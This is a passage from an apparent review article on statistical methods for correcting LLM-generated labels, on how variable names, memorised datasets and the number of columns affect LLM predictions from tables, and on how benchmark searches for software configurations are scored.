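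Design-based supervised learning (DSL) allows the LLM's errors to follow any pattern, but the researcher must know π, the probability that a text is selected for human labeling, for every text, and π must never be zero or close to it. Researchers can check difficult texts more often, but they can't check only the texts that the LLM labels with low confidence, because errors in its high-confidence labels would then have no chance of being found. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) notes that DSL is often more efficient than prediction-powered inference (PPI) for LLM labels, though this varies by setting. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on samples of realistic size and found a tradeoff between bias and variance.

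In tests by Baumann and colleagues, DSL and a related method reduced false positives to the expected rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Yang reports that DSL needs at least 600 to 1,000 human labels before it helps without losing too much precision. With fewer labels, a researcher may do as well using the human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixes of human and LLM labels. But a sample of 100 will miss many real effects, and even 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

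### A bootstrap for mislabelled predictors

Sometimes the AI-generated label is an input to the regression rather than the outcome. Suppose 2% of jobs allow remote work, and a classifier labels 99% of jobs correctly, with as many false positives as false negatives. A quarter of the jobs it labels remote are not remote, and the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs is about a quarter too small.

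To correct this with DSL or PPI, people would have to label a random sample of the same jobs, and that kind of labeling isn't always possible. In one study of charitable giving, researchers inferred donors' race from their names. They could check the method against North Carolina voter records, which listed people's race but not their donations.

Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, designed a method for this situation. It needs only the classifier's rates of false positives and false negatives, and the number of items used to measure them. An ordinary bootstrap can't detect the bias because it treats the AI labels as correct each time it resamples the data. Their "coupled-label" bootstrap works as follows:

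1. For each item, draw a simulated true label and a simulated AI label, which differ at the measured error rates.
2. Generate a new outcome from the simulated true label, using the original regression's estimates.
3. Run the regression again with the simulated AI label.
4. Repeat many times. The average gap between the new estimates and the original one shows the bias, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

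A simpler version treats the AI labels as true and adds errors to them. Christensen and colleagues prove that this version generally gets the bias wrong if the true label is related to the regression's other variables, as remote work probably is to education. They also recommend two adjustments for real samples, one of which allows for uncertainty in the measured error rates.

The method can work with far fewer human labels than DSL, but it relies on stronger assumptions about the errors. The errors have to be rare, their rates in the main data have to match those measured on the outside sample, and they can't be related to the regression's other variables in a way that changes the bias. If a classifier mistook office jobs for remote ones mainly in cities, and the regression included city location, the correction could fail. DSL would still work if people had checked a suitable sample of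 the jobs.

### When the human labels are uncertain

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct, so any systematic mistakes in those labels will carry over into the "corrected" result. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* adds a second stage to DSL, in which adjudicators review a random subset of the human-checked texts and their decisions are used to correct the first set of human labels. This still assumes that the adjudicators are right, though they have fewer texts to consider.

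Some texts may have no correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 LLMs label the same texts with the same codebooks. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the LLMs disagreed most on the texts that also divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people as well as between people and LLMs. The researchers had written most of the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have favoured LLMs, but they found the same pattern with three codebooks from the original studies, which were more detailed.

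If an LLM's labels change a published conclusion, the original labels or the codebook may be at fault. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results that widens as LLMs disagree more about the texts, so researchers don't have to choose a single correct label for an ambiguous text. But the range will be too narrow if the LLMs share a bias, as they did with the German comments about border control.

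## What variable names and memorised data contribute to LLM predictions

An LLM asked to predict the strength of a concrete beam from its width, depth and steel content can do so in three ways. It can use general knowledge, such as that deeper beams are stronger. It can look for a pattern in the measured beams in its prompt. Or it can recall the answer, if the table of beams was in its training data.

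In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three small LLMs with two classical baselines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, which learn only from the examples they are given. They tested every method on six collections of texts, using the same examples. With ten examples per text, all five methods were 88–89% accurate at sorting news by topic, but at judging film reviews the LLMs reached 90–93% and the baselines only 72–73%. The LLMs agreed with the baselines most when the examples were relevant to the new text, and Narnoli and Surdeanu think the LLMs otherwise rely on stored knowledge. That knowledge could include the film reviews' labels, because the reviews have been public since 2013.

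### From five examples to a hundred

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, designed a study to separate these sources. They collected 20 tables from nine scientific fields, on subjects from soil strength to milk teeth. Each table had 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 input columns. Five LLMs predicted one number per row from the named columns and up to 100 examples, without tools or extended reasoning. Seven supervised models received the same examples. The main comparison uses the best three: a random forest, XGBoost (a form of boosted trees) and TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables that can predict from new ones without further training.

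The scores are R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Perfect predictions score 1, always giving the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The table shows medians across the 20 datasets.

| Examples | LLMs with names | LLMs without names | Best three supervised models | TabPFN alone |
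|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.422 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.081 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.227 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.605 | 0.657 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.908 |

With five examples, the LLMs scored 0.43 higher than the supervised models. With 100, they scored only 0.02 higher, and their total absolute error, as a share of the total of the true values, was slightly larger (12.6% against 10.9% for the supervised models). With 100 examples, the choice of LLM mattered more than the choice between an LLM and a supervised model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.917 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.907, about the same as TabPFN, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.767.

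The LLMs' lead at five examples partly reflects how little a supervised model can learn from five rows. The random forest did no better than guessing the average, and few people would train one on so little data. Still, the LLMs made useful predictions from the same five rows.

Without example rows, however, the LLMs' median R² was negative on 16 of the 20 datasets. Wrong units or scale were only part of the problem, because even after the best linear rescaling, the predictions explained only about 11% of the variation. An LLM's guesses would therefore be poor data for a table with no measured labels.

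### Removing and changing the names

Removing the column names and giving the target a generic label eliminated almost all of the LLMs' lead at five examples. Names raised R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of LLM and dataset. With 100 examples, they added only 0.04 to the median R².

Ma and colleagues then altered the names, again with five examples:

| What the LLM saw | Gain in R² over no names |
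|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, with each column multiplied by a hidden factor | 0.234 |
| Correct target name, with the column names shuffled | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Multiplying the columns made knowledge of the quantities' usual sizes useless, but the names could still indicate which inputs mattered and whether each raised or lowered the target. Shuffling the column names removed that information too, and the small gain that remained came almost entirely from the target's name. So a table with wrong or outdated headings would lose most of the benefit, even if every heading were a sensible term from the right field.

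Text values in the table also help. Nine of the datasets had them, such as "male" and "female". In a separate version of the prompt, column names raised R² by 0.274 on these datasets, and showing the original words instead of codes added another 0.214.

Other changes to the prompt made little difference. Telling the LLMs to pay attention to the names raised the median R² by 0.014, and asking them to consider causes raised it by less than 0.001. Extended reasoning improved the predictions in only 49 of 100 combinations and cost about seven times as much. CARTE, a supervised model that can read variable names, gained at most 0.025 from them. The LLMs' advantage seems to come from prior knowledge of the named quantities.

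### Many columns or uninformative names

Ma and colleagues don't break their results down by number of columns, but their figures for individual datasets allow a rough breakdown. This table gives the LLMs' median lead in R² over the three supervised models.

| Input columns | Datasets | Lead with 5 examples | Lead with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 13 | 0.336 | −0.005 |
| 12 to 15 | 4 | 0.388 | −0.012 |
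| 30 | 3 | 0.009 | −0.012 |

The four datasets with 12 to 15 columns are high-dimensional by Senthilkumar and Menzies' threshold, and the LLMs did as well on them as on the narrower ones. This is encouraging, but four datasets are few, and the leads ranged from −0.008 to 0.938.

At 30 columns, the lead had practically gone. But all three of these datasets describe molecules, and their columns are molecular descriptors whose names convey little about the subject. Removing the names hurt the predictions less on these datasets than on most others. The LLMs may have struggled with the number of columns, or they may have had little knowledge to apply, and three datasets can't separate the two explanations. (Garnelo and Czarnecki's column-number experiments avoid this problem, because their columns had only numbers as headings.)

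### When the examples contradict the names

In ordinary data, names and examples usually point the same way, so it is hard to tell which one an LLM is following. Ma and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks from 25 textbook formulas. One of them gives the sag of a loaded beam:

sag = C / (width × depth³)

Doubling a beam's width halves its sag, while doubling its depth divides the sag by eight. In all five examples the width and depth were equal, so the values gave no way to tell the two columns apart. The LLMs then predicted the sag of beams whose width and depth differed. Across the 25 formulas, swapping the two names shifted the predictions in the expected direction in 92% of 2,500 comparisons.

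For 12 of the formulas, the researchers also replaced some examples with contradicting ones, which followed the formula with its inputs swapped. They scored predictions from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contradicting examples). Five contradicting examples moved the median score from 0 to −0.86 with neutral names, and from 0.89 to only −0.24 with the real names.

The "prior weight" measures how much the names hold the predictions back:

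prior weight = (score with names − score without) / (1 − score without)

With five contradicting examples, the weight is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5 and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also varied by subject. On a formula for soil strength, the LLMs' median prediction still followed the names when all five examples contradicted them.

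Four of the LLMs, all but DeepSeek, behaved much like a Bayesian observer, who starts with a belief and updates its odds with each piece of evidence. Gemini's typical starting probability for the relation implied by the names was 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1. Each contradicting example multiplied the odds of the opposite relation by about 1.5, so roughly six examples would make the two relations equally likely. GPT-5.2 would need between three and four.

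A strong prior is useful when it is right. In a version whose 20 examples could not distinguish the two relations, Gemini's typical error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%. But a strong prior also makes an LLM slower to adjust its predictions when the prior is wrong, such as when a database setting does the opposite of what its manual describes.

### When the knowledge is wrong or missing

Real data can produce the same conflict. *Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous from named features such as cap shape and odour. After each mistake in training, GPT-4o received the right answer and wrote a note on how to avoid the error. Its prompt could hold a limited number of these past cases.

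| Past cases in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 40 | 73% |
| 60 | 99.7% |
| 80 | 84% |

When given no past cases, GPT-4o treated an almond smell as a sign of poison. After training, it associated the smell with edible species and gave more weight to other features.

Jia and colleagues call the initial 37% worse than random guessing and blame harmful prior knowledge, but another of their results complicates this explanation. When they asked GPT-4o to write a fixed program for the task, again without past cases, it wrote one that labelled a mushroom poisonous if it smelled foul or fishy and edible otherwise. That program was 90% accurate, so GPT-4o had better knowledge than its direct answers suggested. Programs from two other runs scored about 10%, which is what we would expect if most of the test mushrooms were edible and those programs labelled nearly everything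 poisonous. GPT-4o may therefore have mislabelled mushrooms mainly because it was too cautious.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix with examples. When predicting the outcomes of horses with colic, GPT-4o was 55% accurate without past cases and between 51% and 58% accurate with them, while the best human competitor's model reached 78%. GPT-4o's notes on its mistakes were mostly vague advice, such as to weigh all the signs together, with little on how to do so. On a task about selling insurance to existing customers, accuracy rose from 59% to 73% with 40 past cases, but the best competitor reached 90%.

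### Data the model has already seen

An LLM can also label rows correctly because it has memorised the dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this by giving it all the rows from every class but one, then asking it to label the rows from the missing class. A method that learns only from the examples has never seen the missing label, so it must score zero, as all eight classical baselines did.

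Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two famous teaching datasets, on iris flowers and breast tumours. It also recovered most of the labels on a wine dataset and a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. Variable names could not have helped, since the column headings were only numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki left all four datasets out of their main analyses.

The LLM may be able to pass this probe by guessing. The standard prompt mentions class 0 and class 1, so if every example belongs to class 0 and the new rows look different, class 1 is an easy guess. Guessing can't fully explain the results, because the probe flagged none of four other real two-class datasets. Withholding two of the three iris species at once would be a stricter test, because the LLM would have to give each one the right label.

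Memorised labels can make an LLM seem more accurate than it is. If it has memorised the labels for 40% of a public dataset and labels 70% of the other rows correctly, it will score 82% and beat a classical baseline that scores 78%. On new data it will score 70%, below the baseline. That lower score is the relevant one for labelling new items, so a high score on the iris or breast tumour dataset is almost no evidence that an LLM's labels are good.

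LLMs don't always memorise well-known datasets. GPT-4o predicted who survived the *Titanic* with 79% accuracy when it had no examples, and with 99% accuracy when Jia and colleagues gave it a list of survivors, so it was evidently not recalling each passenger's fate in the first test.

A simpler precaution is to use data that the LLM can't have seen. Six of Ma and colleagues' datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five LLMs. With 100 examples, the LLMs scored between 0.761 and 0.902 on these six, and the supervised models scored between 0.828 and 0.851. Three of the six are less independent of the training data than their release dates suggest, because they cover one month of bicycle-hire and bus services that have published similar data for years.

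The results with five examples are a better check for memorisation, because the examples contribute less to the predictions. On the three new datasets, which cover hydrogen absorption in graphite and the stiffness and hardness of 3D-printed parts, the LLMs led the supervised models by 0.609, 0.528 and 0.336. Another eleven of the 20 datasets had never been public before the study. Memorised rows therefore explain little of the LLMs' lead, which must come mainly from knowledge about the variables.

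### Where LLM predictions should help most

LLM labels for measurable facts should therefore help most when the variables have meaningful names, the LLM's knowledge about them is sound, and there are few measured examples. Database tuning seems to meet these conditions, because the knobs have descriptive names and every measurement takes time. The advantage should shrink as measurements accumulate, and be small from the start if the columns have names like "x7".

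This is a prediction about accuracy across all rows of a table. A search needs only a few very good configurations, which an LLM could miss even if it predicts well on average. It could also suggest a good place to start despite poor average accuracy.

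## What happens to predictions as columns are added

The LLMs that Ma and colleagues tested lost almost all of their lead over supervised models on tables with 30 columns, but those columns also had uninformative names. To separate the effect of the number of columns from that of their names, Garnelo and Czarnecki designed an experiment that varied only the number of columns. They also tested four other common explanations for why LLMs predict badly from tables.

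Claude Opus 4.6 received each table in a single message, as CSV files with numbers for column headings. It could write out an analysis before answering, but could not run code. Eight classical baselines received the same rows: nearest neighbours with one, five and ten neighbours, logistic regression, a random forest, two forms of boosting and a Gaussian process. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped the four memorised datasets and four others on which no baseline beat guessing. This left nine real datasets and two synthetic ones, with 4 to 60 columns.

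Accuracy is hard to compare across datasets, because 70% is a poor result if 70% of the rows belong to one class. They therefore used a normalised score:

score = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best baseline's accuracy − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. A method scores 0 if it matches majority accuracy and 1 if it matches the best baseline's accuracy on the original table. If majority accuracy is 60% and the best baseline reaches 90%, an LLM with 75% accuracy scores 0.5. A method can score above 1 on an altered table because the baseline accuracy still comes from the original. On the original tables, Claude's average score was 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64%.

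### Five suspected causes

The table shows how Claude's score responded to each change. The last column is the correlation between the change and the score.

| Suspected cause | What the researchers varied | Effect on Claude's score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Distance between the classes, in five steps | +0.089 per step | +0.20 |
| CSV format | Number of columns around one that holds the answer | −0.002 per column | −0.17 |
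| Long numbers | Decimal places (1, 4 or 8) | −0.003 per place | −0.02 |
| Too many rows to label at once | Test rows per request | −0.00015 per row | −0.02 |
| Too many columns | Number of columns, by random projection | −0.009 per column | −0.21 |

To test for overlap, Garnelo and Czarnecki moved all the rows of one class in steps along a straight line, starting with the centres of the two classes at the same point and ending when the classes no longer overlapped along that line. At the last step every baseline succeeded, but Claude's accuracy was only about 40% of the way from always guessing the majority class to full accuracy. Removing the overlap helped so little that overlap can't be the main problem.

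The CSV format is a plausible cause because it lists a table row by row, which puts the values of one column far apart in the text. To test whether Claude could still follow a column, the researchers added the correct answer as an extra column to both the training and test rows. Claude found and copied it almost perfectly, even with up to 60 other columns. So Claude can read a wide table, but copying one column is much easier than combining information from thirty, and the format may still interfere with the harder task.

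Rounding the values didn't change the results for Claude or any baseline. Sending the test rows in two or four batches made no difference either, and Claude's average score stayed at 0.41. Even the smallest batches had about eight rows, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would do with one row at a time.

### Random projection

The number of columns is harder to vary fairly, since deleting columns also deletes information. Random projection avoids much of this problem by replacing the original columns with any chosen number of new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. If a table lists age, weight and height, one new column might be 0.3 × age + 0.8 × weight + 0.1 × height, and the next would combine them in other proportions. With enough new columns, rows that were close together stay close together, so a method can still learn from the table even though no single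 column means anything.

Garnelo and Czarnecki projected each dataset to 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to its original number. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, and from about 16 columns it was at or below majority guessing on most datasets. The baselines' scores held steady or rose by up to 0.012 per column. Projecting to more columns preserves more of the original information, which allowed the baselines to improve, but Claude got worse despite having that information.

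The experiment that spread two-dimensional data over 4 to 64 columns removed that complication. Its 20 synthetic datasets were points on a plane, in patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards. Only Claude's score fell as columns were added. The added columns contain no new information, because almost any two of them are enough to recover the original points.

### How strong the evidence is

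A correlation of −0.21 is weak. The number of columns accounts for about 4% of the variation in Claude's scores (0.21² = 0.044). The correlation in the CSV test, which Garnelo and Czarnecki describe as flat, was nearly as large. There were 60 combinations of dataset and column number, and a correlation of −0.21 across 60 independent results would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11).

The slopes are more informative, because over 60 columns a loss of 0.009 per column adds up to more than half the distance between the best baseline and majority guessing, compared with about a tenth in the CSV test. Garnelo and Czarnecki also report a downward trend on every dataset, which a pooled correlation can hide when the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. The decline is probably not linear, though, because at 0.009 per column, going from 2 to 16 columns would lower a score by only 0.13, too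 little to bring a good score down to zero. The finding about wide tables also rests on few examples, since only six of the 11 datasets originally had 16 or more columns, and two of those were synthetic.

Random projection reliably preserves distances if the weights average zero, as they would if drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The paper and its appendix describe the weights only as uniform and give no range. If they were drawn from 0 to 1, the default in the usual Python function, every new column would contain much of the same sum of the original columns. Any two new columns would then have a correlation of about 0.75 if the original columns were unrelated and varied equally, and the useful information would lie in the small differences between them. The published code for some of the synthetic data uses a range of −1 to 1, so the projection weights may also average zero.

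Uncentred weights would make the task harder, but they can't easily explain why it gets harder with every added column. On the plane patterns, Claude could have done as well with 64 columns as with four by ignoring all but the first four.

Projection also lengthens the numbers, because a weighted sum of whole numbers usually has many decimal places. The longest prompt in the projection experiment had about 103,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that an LLM processes), compared with 63,000 in the CSV test on the same datasets. The rounding test used only the original tables, so long numbers may have made Claude's predictions worse on the projected tables.

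A more important limit is that projected columns have no meaning. Claude never saw the variable names, but values in familiar units can still be recognisable without them. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) removed both cues from data that GPT-4 had not memorised. When they replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on and put every column on the same scale, its accuracy at predicting income fell from 77% to 57%. The decline that Garnelo and Czarnecki found therefore applies to columns the LLM knows nothing about. Ma and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 15 named columns.

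The projection results also come from Claude alone. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested one other model, Qwen3-235B, but only on the two-column plane patterns. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds a competing tabular model called Nexus, and the paper recommends purpose-built models, citing the company's own white paper. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, especially of the choices the paper leaves unstated.

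### Two other tests of the same question

Bordt and colleagues had already found some confirmation of this. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple task without any projection. Each column held random numbers centred on zero, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of the columns was positive. With 20 examples and two columns, both LLMs did about as well as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Every method got worse as the number of columns grew, because 20 examples give less information about a longer list of weights, but the LLMs got worse faster.

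More examples helped GPT-4. With eight columns and 200 examples, it did as well as nearest neighbours but not as well as logistic regression. GPT-3.5 hardly improved. This experiment makes it unlikely that the decline is specific to Claude or an artifact of the projection.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris et al., 2026) seems to contradict this. Open LLMs with 8 to 32 billion parameters predicted the output of an unknown function after up to 49 examples. The functions had one to four inputs, and the number of inputs made no noticeable difference to the error.

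This is weak evidence against a decline. Four inputs is very few, and at the rate Garnelo and Czarnecki measured, going from one column to four would lower the normalised score by less than 0.03.

The task also left little room for a difference to appear. Akata and colleagues drew functions that varied around zero and added random noise with the same variance as the functions. A method that always answered zero would have an average error of about 0.036, while one that knew each function exactly would still have an error of 0.025. With four inputs, even the nearest of 49 examples is typically about seven units away, on a scale from 0 to 29. Such an example is practically useless for the functions that changed over short distances, so even an ideal method should have done worse than with one input. An experiment that doesn't detect this unavoidable loss could easily miss a flaw in the LLM.

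### What the LLM does with the columns

With two columns, Claude's predictions resemble those of a method that relies on nearby points. For each two-dimensional pattern, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points and had it label a grid of 400 others ten times. They compared its majority answers with those of 252 versions of classical methods. The closest match, a Gaussian process, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, and a nearest-neighbour method agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near the boundaries between classes. Distance-based methods were also the best matches for Qwen3-235B.

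No classical method closely matched Claude's answers on the 11 main datasets. The 30 best methods each agreed with Claude on between 64.0% and 64.8% of the rows. Claude's answers agreed with the correct labels about as often, so this level of agreement is almost no evidence of how Claude reached its answers.

The researchers tested whether Claude was following a classical method but guessing more often as the table got wider. They replaced some of each method's predictions with the majority class, letting the share replaced depend on the number of columns. Even when they tuned that share to fit Claude's answers, agreement with Claude rose by at most 0.64 percentage points.

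Some of the mismatch may come from randomness in Claude's answers. The grid test used a vote over ten runs, but the comparison on the main datasets used single answers, and Garnelo and Czarnecki don't report how often Claude would repeat them. Suppose two runs on a two-class table agreed on only 55% of the rows, with every row equally uncertain. Even a method that always predicted Claude's more likely answer would then match a single run only 66% of the time. Asking Claude each question several times would show how close 64.8% is to the highest match possible.

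Claude's own explanations don't help much. In a separate test on the 20 plane patterns, the researchers gave it 160 labelled points and asked for 40 predictions, the rule behind them and a formula for that rule. They judged the results by eye:

- On six patterns, the predictions and the rule both matched the data.
- On four, the predictions matched but the rule did not.
- On ten, neither matched.

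The stated rule was therefore wrong on 14 of the 20 patterns, so researchers should not report such a rule as the way an LLM assigned its labels. Claude's poor predictions on ten patterns also complicate the claim that it does well with two columns. It may have done worse because it also had to produce a rule, but these were the easiest tables in the study.

### Possible reasons for the decline

Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know the mechanism. Claude may keep comparing whole rows, as it seems to do with two columns, until there is too much arithmetic for it to do accurately. The synthetic tables had 120 training rows, 30 test rows and 32 columns, so comparing every test row with every training row takes 115,200 subtractions. A nearest-neighbour program does them exactly, but an LLM that answers without running code can at best approximate them. A small error in a distance can lead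 it to choose the wrong neighbour, which could belong to any class. The researchers' majority-class guessing would not reproduce errors of this kind.

*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea by comparing LLMs with a simple vote among similar rows. On 19 datasets with 6 to 57 named columns, a program found the eight training rows most similar to each test row, and four open LLMs predicted the label from those eight. The strongest LLM, Gemma3-27B, was 85.3% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a vote among the same eight rows that gave closer rows more weight. The other three LLMs trailed the vote by about two to four percentage points.

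When the program instead measured similarity between text versions of the rows, the vote's accuracy dropped to 70%, and the accuracy of the two LLMs tested dropped by a similar amount or more. Finding the right rows thus mattered far more than what the LLM did with them. This is still only indirect evidence about the number of columns, because an LLM can score well here by copying the most common of the eight labels. But Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 points when the labels were evenly or almost evenly split, which suggests that it sometimes used the columns too.

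The length of the text is another possible explanation, because more columns mean a longer prompt, with more digits between any two values the LLM has to compare. The CSV test shows that length doesn't stop Claude from copying a column, but no experiment has separated the effect of length from the effect of the number of useful columns. Adding columns of zeros would be a simple way to do so.

LLMs may also have had too little training on this task, since ordinary text contains few wide tables of unnamed numbers with a label to infer. If so, more training should help. Akata and colleagues trained their LLMs further on functions of one input and brought the errors closer to those of a Gaussian process, but this is weak evidence about wide tables.

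### LLMs that run code

An LLM that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked LLMs questions that required predicting something, such as a person's likely insurance bill, from tabular data on past cases. The questions didn't mention that a prediction was needed. The table shows scores for predicting a single value, where 1 is perfect. The hints named the column to predict and described the others.

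| Model | No code | With code | With code and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Code alone helped little, partly because some of the LLMs didn't use it to predict. Qwen3 often searched the table for an answer that wasn't there, or calculated a simple average. DeepSeek trained a predictive model in more than 60% of cases. A program that chose among tree ensembles and TabPFN scored 0.76 when Ji and colleagues gave it the correct inputs. Its task was easier because it didn't have to interpret the question, but the best LLM scored lower even with hints. The study didn't vary the number of columns, so it can't show whether code removes the decline on wide tables.

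LLMs can also help build the predictor. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), an LLM wrote alternative versions of the parts of a prediction program, such as the step that prepares the data. An ordinary search then found the best combination for each of 45 datasets, which improved the average ranking of nearly every family of methods. Because the LLM never labels a row in this approach, its difficulty with many columns matters much less.

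These studies cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 may perform better on wide tables, with or without code.

### Models built for tables

TabPFN, which did well in Ma and colleagues' comparison, is a tabular foundation model. Like LLMs, these models learn in context, but they are trained on tables instead of text and represent numbers differently. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest version turns each value into a set of numerical signals, including its rank among the training values in the same column. An LLM would have to work out that rank from digits scattered through the text.

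The first TabPFN accepted up to 100 columns and 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to 6,000 columns and a million rows. Learning from examples in a single pass can therefore work with far more than 16 columns, so the LLM's breakdown at that width is more likely due to its text format and training than to the general approach.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets, and counted a table as high-dimensional if it had more than 100 columns. On such tables, the foundation models were competitive when there were at most 100,000 training rows. Tree ensembles and conventional neural networks were better on larger datasets, and on those where predictions were tested on a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

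Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place on this benchmark and narrowed those gaps, with particularly strong results on wide tables. The company helped create both the benchmark and the model, although the data and code are public. A rival model, *FTFM* (2026), ranked first of 29 methods on the classification datasets it covered, ahead of the previous TabPFN.

Neither benchmark result includes a general-purpose LLM, and Garnelo and Czarnecki's baselines don't include a tabular foundation model. In the closest direct comparison, by Ma and colleagues, TabPFN overtook the typical LLM as the number of examples grew. For a wide table with unnamed columns and at least about a hundred labelled rows, a tabular foundation model or a tree ensemble is the safer choice.

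## How searches for good settings are run and scored

A stream-processing system handles data continuously as it arrives. Its operator usually wants high throughput (a lot of data handled per second) and low latency (a short delay for each item). One widely used table records how such a system performed with different values of three settings, which control how long the data source waits and how many workers split and count the incoming text. These are three of its best rows and its worst:

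| Spout_wait | Spliters | Counters | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17 | 23,075 | 158.68 |
| 8 | 6 | 17 | 22,887 | 172.74 |
| 9 | 6 | 17 | 22,799 | 156.83 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 310 | 9,421 |

The best throughput is 74 times the worst, but no row is best on both goals. An operator without the table would have to run the system once for every row. Testing the combinations of 11 settings in the video encoder x264, for example, took 1,536 hours. A practical search therefore has to find a good configuration within a label budget, often a few dozen measured labels.

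### Tables with hidden answers

The stream-processing table belongs to *MOOT* (Menzies, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 120 optimisation tasks, mostly from published software engineering studies. Its tables have from three to more than a thousand settings, with a median of 11. Senthilkumar and Menzies used 49 of the tables to test LLM warm starts.

Every MOOT table contains the outcomes for all its rows. To imitate a real search, the test program shows the settings but hides the outcomes, and each label the search uses reveals the outcomes of one row. Researchers can then repeat a search many times with little effort, and everyone works with the same data. If a table is sorted from best to worst, they must shuffle the rows first, because otherwise a method that simply took the first row would get the best result without searching.

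An LLM can propose a configuration that isn't in the table. The program then replaces it with the nearest recorded row, after putting the settings on a common scale. If an LLM proposed 12, 5 and 17 for the stream processor, for example, the program might score it as 10, 6 and 17. (The 2025 warm-start paper by Senthilkumar and Menzies describes the replacement as coming from the few rows already labelled. The LLM's proposals would then add nothing new, so this is probably a slip for the whole table.)

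Replacing an invented configuration with the nearest recorded row has two drawbacks. First, an invented configuration can never score better than the best recorded row. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) point out in *Can AI be Easy?* that this kind of scoring therefore favours methods that choose among existing rows over methods that invent new ones. Second, the score is a poor measure of the LLM's proposal if the nearest row is far away.

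The second drawback is worst on tables with many settings. MOOT's XOMO tables, which simulate NASA software projects, have 23 settings with about five levels each. There are roughly 10^16 possible combinations, and each table holds 10,000 of them. If the rows and the proposal were both random, even the row that matched the proposal on the most settings would typically differ from it on about ten settings. A poor score on such a table could therefore be due to the replacement as much as to the LLM's proposal.

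### One score for several goals

A search needs a single number to rank configurations. The LLM warm-start studies use the Chebyshev distance. The program scales each goal so that the lowest value in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, which makes the ideal configuration one with a throughput of 1 and a latency of 0. The score is the largest gap between a configuration and this ideal:

D = max |scaled value − ideal value|

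| Configuration | Throughput | Latency | Gaps | Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lower score is better, so A ranks above B even though B has higher throughput. A very good result on one goal can't make up for a bad one on another. The ideal configuration usually doesn't exist, so even the best row in a table tends to score above 0.

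Other measures can rank the same rows differently. "Distance to heaven" is the square root of the average squared gap. A configuration with gaps of 0.30 and 0 scores 0.21 and beats one with two gaps of 0.25, which scores 0.25. Chebyshev distance reverses the order. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used distance to heaven to guide several search methods but scored their results by Chebyshev distance, which puts those methods at a slight disadvantage on tables with more than one goal.

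The scaling also depends on the worst rows. In the stream-processing table, the second row's latency is 9% higher than the first row's. But latencies in the table go up to at least 9,421, so after scaling the difference is less than 0.002 and barely affects the score.

### Three classical searchers

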